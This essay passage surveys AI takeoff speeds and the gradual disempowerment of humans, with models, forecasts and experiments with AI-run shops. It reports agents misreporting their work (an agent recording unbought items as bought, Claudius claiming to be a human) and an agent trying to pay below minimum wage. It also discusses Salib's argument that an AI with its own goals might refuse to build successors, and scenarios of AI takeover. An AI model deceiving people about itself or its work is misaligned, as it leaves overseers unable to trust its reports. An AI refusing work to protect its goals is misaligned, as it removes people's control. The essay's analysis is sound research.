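The process is the same in both columns, but people have two or three generations to adjust in the first and barely half a generation in the second. In both cases, half the time to parity passes before AI-run firms produce a tenth of output, so the change looks minor for years. It may also feel like prosperity, because in the slower case the other firms produce nearly eight times as much as they did at the start by the time their share has fallen to half.

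A constant growth gap is a strong assumption. Shortages of electricity or chips could narrow the gap, and AI-run firms could widen it by taking customers from other firms. The calculation also leaves out ownership, and a firm run by software could still pay all its profits to people.

Critch seems to have something like the faster case in mind. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, in addition to other dangers from AI. He thought people would most likely cede control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, but it illustrates how a gradual change could still happen quickly.

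### When crises crowd out prevention

A government might not act even with decades of warning. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, attributes this to policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises before larger but less visible dangers. Sahoo argues that this tendency would get worse once AI systems chose which problems officials saw, and would eventually remove people from decisions altogether. Most experts instead treat it as a problem of attention that better procedures could fix.

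The paper describes three effects that reinforce one another. Systems that select information for how well it holds attention make brief, emotional issues look more urgent than slow ones, so the brief ones get more funding. Each crisis then takes money and skilled staff away from prevention. An economist who could have forecast a collapse leaves because the work keeps getting interrupted, and after some decades nobody in the institution knows how to make such forecasts. Meanwhile the AI systems go on applying the values that people gave them years earlier, and no one there can challenge them any longer. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive at every step, so officials have a reason to skip it.

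In Sahoo's simulations, institutions lose the ability to recover after 15 to 20 years. Common remedies, such as letting people contest automated decisions, postpone that point to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo prefers deliberately inefficient remedies, including prevention budgets that are protected even in emergencies and a rule that people must debate some decisions, however long it takes.

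The numbers come from a model and depend on the rates put into it, so they are weak evidence about any real government. Crises may plausibly draw resources away from prevention, but a visible disaster can also prompt governments to invest in it. The United States created federal deposit insurance after thousands of banks had failed in the early 1930s, and it has prevented many bank runs since. Sahoo's effects would have to be strong enough to outweigh this kind of response, and the simulations cannot show whether they would be.

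### Whether owning the machines is enough

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning the machines would protect people for long. A family with shares in the automated battery company could live on dividends instead of wages and vote at the annual meeting, but Millidge points to the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Before the industrial revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. They could have bought the factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, in many countries peacefully.

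Millidge thinks the landowners lost it partly because the most valuable assets were new, and knowing about land did not help anyone judge a steel mill. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed the landowners' money. Investors today have a similar problem, since a fund that buys shares in every large company does not own the start-ups that may replace them. Shareholders also know much less than managers about what happens inside a firm, and they would know even less if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than people do.

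Millidge argues that small losses also add up. He supposes that AI agents can build up wealth and that they capture 1 per cent of the value in each round of investment. The original owners' share would then fall to half after 69 rounds, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. He believes that newcomers capture more than half of the value today, in which case a single round would be enough. Faster growth also shortens each round. But he accepts that people might live far better than they do now, that their political power would probably outlast their economic power, and that the process could take many decades or even centuries.

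The law does not let AI agents own property, which is an obstacle to this kind of leakage. The obstacle may not be large, because an agent could control money through a willing person or a company that it effectively ran.

When Millidge posted *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, readers disputed its historical claims. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their position, and that revolution and land reform ruined many more. Another reader asked what had become of the typical aristocrat, which would be better evidence than the fate of a few famous families.

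A harder objection to answer, from the same discussion, is that the landowners lost out to people with goals of their own. If AI systems reliably worked for their owners and were as capable as any others, a landowner would in effect have loyal engineers, managers and entrepreneurs. Millidge partly concedes this by proposing to allow useful AI agents that follow human instructions but prevent the emergence of independent ones that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way.

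One reader doubted that people's loss of power would be bad, arguing that sophisticated AI agents might deserve a share in the future as much as our children do, and that many aristocrats gained from industry even as their class declined. Another replied that this amounts to siding in advance with whoever wins, and that the winners might not care about us in return.

If AI does stay loyal, the existing pattern of ownership could last too long. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Alexander's later blog, sets out the argument that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice and so earn the same return, which would keep each person's share of total wealth roughly where it was at the Singularity. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, on the economist Philip Trammell's blog, gives a reason wealth might become even more concentrated. It reports Thomas Piketty's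 finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Good AI advice might remove the first advantage but not the second. Unequal ownership would matter much more once most income came from machines instead of work.

So even if Millidge is wrong about owners, people who own nothing would still have to rely on generosity or votes. Generosity could become cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold before its owners could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is about 16 doublings, which would take less than three years if the economy doubled every two months. But the post also warns that powerful people would have less incentive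 to care about everyone else, so they might not give the money even if they could afford to.

### An AI for each person

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests and keep pace with an automated economy. A tenant's delegate could read a proposed housing law, notice a clause that would raise the rent, and organise 10,000 other tenants' delegates against it in an afternoon. Such delegates would address the lack of time and expertise that leaves the boards in Critch's story confused about their own firms.

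However, an AI delegate does not give its client anything to bargain with. A tenant who has no savings and whose labour nobody needs has only a vote to offer. The landlord's delegate might also have more computing power and argue better. If a business owner asks a delegate how to avoid bankruptcy, its honest advice may be to replace the staff before a competitor does. Even perfectly loyal AI could therefore speed up a race to replace workers that its users would like to end.

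Loyal AI could also help them end it. Competitors who would all rather keep some human staff could have their delegates negotiate an agreement to do so and check that everyone kept it. Its success would depend on enforcement, as with treaties between states. Good information alone is often not enough. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still struggled to act together.

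### States that live on oil

Countries that live on oil or minerals give some idea of how a government might behave when hardly anyone's work matters. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its money from such resources instead of from taxes on its citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these governments become more independent of the public, because untaxed citizens take less part in politics and the money buys the loyalty of the army and the elite. Governments also look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners, but this is a poorer guide because pensioners vote and have working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them.

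Governments with large oil incomes have treated their citizens very differently. Norway was already an established democracy with high taxes when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969. It has since saved much of the income in a public fund, and it still taxes wages and holds free elections. Qatar does not tax wages, and it gives its citizens free schooling and health care and often a government job, but an emir holds the power. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich from the 1990s while most people stayed poor. These cases suggest that how a government uses oil money depends heavily on the institutions the country has when the money arrives.

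Statistical evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is also mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Many Middle Eastern autocracies are older than their oil industries.

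Qatar also complicates the link between being needed and being well treated. Foreign migrants do most of the work there but cannot vote and have few rights, partly because an employer can easily replace any one of them. Citizens live comfortably although the economy needs their labour far less. But they fill many state posts, and the ruling family wants their support. Their position resembles relative disempowerment, in that they live well but have little control over the government.

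Even the richest oil states still need human soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order or join a coup. Oil wealth has therefore removed only part of these governments' dependence on people, whereas AI might remove all of it. Oil states show that a government can treat people well after it stops needing their taxes, but there is no precedent for how a government would treat people if it didn't need their obedience either.

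### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people put up surprisingly little resistance in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues. He makes the same main criticism of a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows the process down, such as organised opposition from the people it harms.

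He offers several precedents. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks such conflict could grow, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people who make their living from AI and one of people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

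Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect that AI-equipped police could predict it and shut it down. Jedlička is right that they say little about what happens before the police have such tools, but his own examples offer little reassurance. He grants that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Such resistance is most powerful early, when people do most of the work and have the least reason to be alarmed. In the illustration of the growing AI-run firms, this is the long period before their share reaches a tenth.

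Jedlička also doubts that the loss of influence would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong worker protections, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that countries that hold back would preserve their people's influence but fall behind economically, so people might have the least power in the strongest economies. That is a serious danger if the stronger countries use their wealth to coerce the others. Otherwise, a country could remain poorer than its neighbours for a long time and still govern itself.

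The "social singularity" in Jedlička's title is a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological Singularity. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is about to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. He does not estimate how likely such a break is. If enough voters came to believe their jobs would disappear within five years, they could elect a government that banned automated firms, or one that gave every citizen shares in them. The shares would provide an income that did not depend on work while most people still had jobs.

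## Whether AI capability grows smoothly enough for society to change first

Voters who wanted shares in automated firms would need those firms to become profitable while people still had some power over them. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly AI goes from its first large effects on the economy to superintelligence. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected this to take very little time, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades. In 2018, one of the gradualists made the disagreement more exact by proposing a test that could count against his own side.

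### Christiano's test

*Takeoff speeds*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes more than 23 years to double.

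AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of such trends, compares Christiano's test with the categories in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many takeoffs that count as slow under Christiano's test would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. AI Impacts also looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found none since about 3000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are little more than guesses.

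Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built AI that is merely very powerful. The weaker system might raise economic growth to 50 per cent a year, and he thought the gap between the two was likely to be years. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear reactor also had a weaker predecessor, a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it existed only an hour earlier. A weaker AI may likewise precede a stronger one by too little time to change anything. Christiano still gave such a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's later blog.

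Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* describes a path that passes the test. World output doubles over the 20 years to 2025, then in 10 years, 5 years, 2 years and 1 year, with the last doubling ending in 2043. Christiano had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader objected that published long-range forecasts, including a review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, showed no acceleration by 2050.

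Even a path that passes may give little warning. A LessWrong discussion, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, supposes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from the same level as human output to three times that level. In the table, human output grows by 3 per cent a year, and the right-hand columns add a case in which AI output quadruples every year.

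| Year | World growth if AI output triples | AI share at year's end | World growth if AI output quadruples | AI share at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth before the doubling year | 6% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Third before | 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Second before | 23% | 25% | 12% | 11% |
| Last before | 52% | 49% | 36% | 33% |
| Doubling year | 100% | 74% | 100% | 65% |

If AI output triples each year, the economy grows by 119 per cent over the first four years and passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If it quadruples each year, the economy grows by only 67 per cent and fails, but machines still produce a third of world output before the doubling year begins. Early forms of machine-run firms could therefore appear even in what Christiano defines as a fast takeoff. There would be little time to adapt to them, however, because the machines' share rises from 3 per cent to a third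 in two years, and many governments need longer than that to pass and apply a major law.

The model assumes people buy AI output at every stage, but in Yudkowsky's story, the seed AI may earn almost nothing until it no longer needs customers.

Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, instead measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's posts, gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. Alexander compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still dangerously steep to ski down.

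### When improvement feeds on itself

Most models of runaway AI growth start from the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p describes how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so capability at first grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Exponent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | In the long run |
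|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Doublings take longer and longer |
| p = 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Doublings always take the same time |
| p = 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | A becomes infinite after 10 years |

If p is below 1, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than better AI can offset it. If p equals 1, the two effects balance and percentage growth is steady. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total, as in Vinge's runaway.

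The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this equation makes a true runaway look easier than it is. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If this time can never fall below some minimum, even a minute, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date.

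A round of improvement can take seconds when an AI agent rewrites the software around a model, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick rounds to stop producing improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes a system better at research. In the path he considers plausible, growth starts at the steady pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work, settles at the much faster steady pace of machine research, and finally levels off.

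This weakens the claim that progress will become vertical, but progress could still be too fast for a parliament to keep up. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Larger improvements between releases would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

No one can predict the outcome from a few years of data, either. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, growth would be accelerating, but the same pattern could continue forever without capability becoming infinite. Whether there is a runaway depends on all future returns to research, and differences in p near 1 that are too small to measure at present lead to very different results.

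In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) suggests another reason AI capability might grow more slowly. An AI system able to do leading research would have no reliable way to make a more capable successor share its goals, so it might decline to build one for the same reason that some people want AI companies to stop. The argument requires a system that has its own goals to protect and can refuse the work. A company would probably try to train this reluctance out of its research agents, and an agent that simply followed instructions wouldn't have it.

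### The slowest step

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI makes nine months of the work instantaneous. If the remaining month still takes a month, the project is only ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

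The same limit can apply inside AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider two computing processes that a laboratory needs, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. If the resources the two processes use add up, the overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When the two start out equal and AI improves only the second, even infinite improvement at most doubles the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress is likely to come in spurts, each stalling unless AI also starts to improve the part that limits overall progress.

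Bottlenecks seem to favour a gradual transition, but they can delay almost all the acceleration until the end, even when automation advances at a steady pace. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year. The work goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year the last human step disappears, and human work no longer limits the speed. Institutions would have very little time to get used to machines that work without people, because the machines would still have needed people for the first nine years.

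The last tenth may remain hard to automate for a long time. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and a power station takes time to permit and build. Delays like these led Max More to expect a surge instead of a Singularity. If such steps cannot be removed, the overall speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

Bottlenecks also make world output a misleading measure for Christiano's test. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in the economy almost free and the other half hardly any cheaper. Measured output rises by much the same amount whether prices in the first half fall to a tenth or a ten-thousandth of what they were, because most spending then goes to the other half. World output could grow modestly while machines took over whole industries, and people could fail to notice how much had changed.

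### What the history of growth suggests

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, his fitted curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never grown that fast. By these figures, each period's growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another period followed the same pattern, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

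Hanson also found that the industrial revolution was smoother than the transition to farming, because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming replaced hunting and its faster growth soon dominated. By analogy, the next transition would be fairly smooth as long as machine work required human work alongside it, and abrupt once that was no longer necessary.

Two transitions are a small sample to generalise from, and the same history can be read differently. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. That is a single accelerating curve, with p equal to 2, and doesn't require separate growth modes. On Kremer's reading, an acceleration caused by AI would resume an old trend that faltered in the later twentieth century, when population growth slowed,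 whereas on Hanson's it would start something new. Neither reading is much help in predicting whether the next change would take ten years or one.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for more immediate signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He argued that rapid improvement in computing can cause runaway growth only if information can replace other goods in what people buy or other inputs in how firms produce. He reasoned that if a singularity were close, consumers should spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, productivity growth should accelerate, owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

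Most of the tests failed. Productivity growth in particular had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, as the theory required, but so slowly that his extrapolation put any crossing many decades away.

Nordhaus's data end before modern AI agents, and some of the numbers would be different now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which should bring the investment test closer to being met. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. But Nordhaus's tests detect a singularity only after it has begun to affect the whole economy, so they will lag if AI first speeds up research within a few laboratories.

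### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The inputs to AI have grown steadily for about a decade. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending on it and 3-fold from more efficient algorithms to get about 11-fold, which they round down to tenfold. Steady growth in inputs does not imply steady growth in ability. Ability rises in a straight line if every further step needs ten times the computing power, but it rises tenfold a year if it is proportional to computing power.

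METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI systems, tries to measure AI capability directly. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
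| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. Faster doubling leaves much less time to prepare. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about two and a half years at the older pace, a year and a half at four months per doubling, and 13 months at 89 days.

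These numbers have weaknesses. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to a fifth, and some values in the table predate the correction. METR also regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones, so the measure no longer works for the most capable models, whose results would be the most interesting. Ord adds that the horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. It could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at this kind of task, even if the model still learned slowly or lacked originality.

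The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has no such ceiling yet. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch, progress became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 and has since run at 14 or 15 points a year. Progress appears to have sped up once and then continued at a steady rate.

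A straight line on an index can correspond to exponential change in real-world results, as Ord shows with chess. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Choosing the scale, the field and the years can make almost any history look smooth. Society has to adapt to the work that AI systems can take over, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that.

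In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, compared the scenario's forecasts with events. It concluded that measurable progress during 2025 had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 32 months from publication to superintelligence would become about 49, moving the date from December 2027 to spring 2029. The scenario relies on progress accelerating later, and one slower year at the start is weak evidence about whether it will. But the forecast, which was far above most people's expectations, overestimated the speed of measurable progress by less than a factor of two in its first year.

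### Whether AI research has begun to run away

The general indices might not show the start of a runaway, because it would begin inside a few companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures may be inaccurate, but rating errors alone probably don't explain such a large rise in six months.

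Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Bottlenecks make this less surprising. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left everything else unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures that show the same contrast. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that AI now improves eight times as fast.

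Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close this loop is to sustaining itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers, the computing power and every other outside input stopped growing. Whether it occurs depends on the product of three responses, each a percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

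- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the one before. They estimate the response of algorithms to research at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and Epoch's index. For the product to exceed 1, the response of research effort to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point gain on the index, such as the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

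They have only a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, this comes to about 9 per cent per point, below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold gain is also probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

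But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the last four points would have brought 19 per cent each, and we would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of cases, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

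In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration, but they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. On the best reading of the numbers, AI research had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026 but was moving in that direction, at a speed nobody has measured well.

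Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as software, mathematics and the efficiency of its own training. The abilities needed in a hospital or a ministry could lag, because nobody can score a diagnosis or a policy within seconds. A software company without human staff could then appear years before a construction company or a government without them. People would see early forms of the new social structures in a few industries, but might wrongly infer from the lack of change elsewhere that the rest was far off. Cunningham and colleagues add that a very capable narrow system might discover a better way for machines to learn, and the lagging abilities could then catch up quickly.

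### What reaches people outside the laboratory

Smooth progress inside a laboratory helps society adapt only if people can use the systems along the way, because institutions learn little from systems they have only read about. Courts work out who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes after someone has bought one and been harmed. Insurers set premiums from claims, and a tax office learns which cases to leave to software by giving it some and checking for errors.

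GPT-6 Astra illustrates the gap. OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026, after classing it as its first to reach the "Critical" risk level for cyberattacks under its own safety rules. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. People can therefore get used to Astra doing office work and programming, but hardly at all to its use in attacking or defending computer networks. If another company releases an equally capable model without restrictions, most banks and hospitals will face several years' worth of progress in cyber capabilities in one day.

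Such a jump occurs when a laboratory holds versions back and then releases one. If it instead released every version exactly a year late, the public would see the same smooth curve a year later. With a doubling every four months, a company that released nothing for a year would then present its customers with an eightfold improvement. Recent pauses in training and release could have a similar effect if research continued during them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds back its best systems in this way.

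Restricting access can also make the effects of a new system more gradual. If defenders get a powerful tool for finding software flaws some months before attackers do, they can repair the worst flaws, and the later general release does less damage. Restriction is probably better for dangerous abilities, even though it leaves most people without practice. The argument for it is much weaker for ordinary work such as bookkeeping or scheduling, where early use mainly teaches firms and regulators what to expect.

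Companies could close some of the gap by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to disclose their generation times. With these figures, a legislature could see AI progress accelerating months before the resulting products went on sale, and could start drafting rules on liability or on taxing machine-run firms. Insurers and tax offices would still have to wait until they had a system to try.

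## How far firms, work and income have changed by 2026

Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents run real shops, with real money at stake and customers who try to trick them. These shops give the most direct evidence on whether a firm could work without staff. The evidence on work and income comes from surveys, payroll records, public funds and cash payments, some of which are much older than modern AI.

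### Shops that AI runs

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the agent's instructions in *Project Vend*. They told it that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging system. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent, called Claudius, lost money. It claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

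In the second phase, the two companies used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, track orders and collect payment before buying anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius still had to ask a person before every purchase, because Anthropic had not given it a way to pay.

One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model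 and sharing its blind spots. This is a general problem for firms made of copies, because a manager that makes the same mistakes as its staff will not catch many of them.

Customers also found new ways to mislead the agents. Both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked their own machine into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

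The later profits are weak evidence that a firm without staff could cover its costs. The shop had a friendly landlord and a captive market, and it relied on people to stock the shelves and rescue the agents from bad deals.

In 2026 Andon Labs put Luna, an AI agent based on Claude, in charge of a San Francisco store (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

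The store had lost about $13,000 by April, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the store needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is nearly $250 a day. After four months the loss had reached $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. At that rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about ten weeks.

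Many new boutiques lose money, and nobody ran a matching store with a human manager for comparison, so Luna's mistakes as a manager are more informative than the store's financial results. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the store without staff and forced it to close. It also excused 27 late arrivals and posted an employee's salary in a public channel. One employee, Kaia Rivera, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

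In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. HRKatha (2026), a trade publication, describes the dismissal as Luna's recommendation and says it was not entirely autonomous.

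Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of these orders. The baristas put them on display as a "Hall of Shame". The café still passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities.

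Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is much more optimistic than these episodes suggest. At a *Fortune* magazine conference in June 2026, he said he doubted that people could run the vending machine much better (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He guessed that AI could run a business like Walmart in two years and a health-care business in five. He has a commercial interest in this view, but he conceded that agents do best in simple operations. Before the conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists had sent one of his agents dozens of requests at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event.

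That failure matters for growth, because a firm grows by handling more things at once. Better models may well fix it, but the need for people to do physical work is harder to remove. A second store like Luna's would need its own two or three people to open the doors and fill the shelves, so the hours people work would roughly double along with sales.

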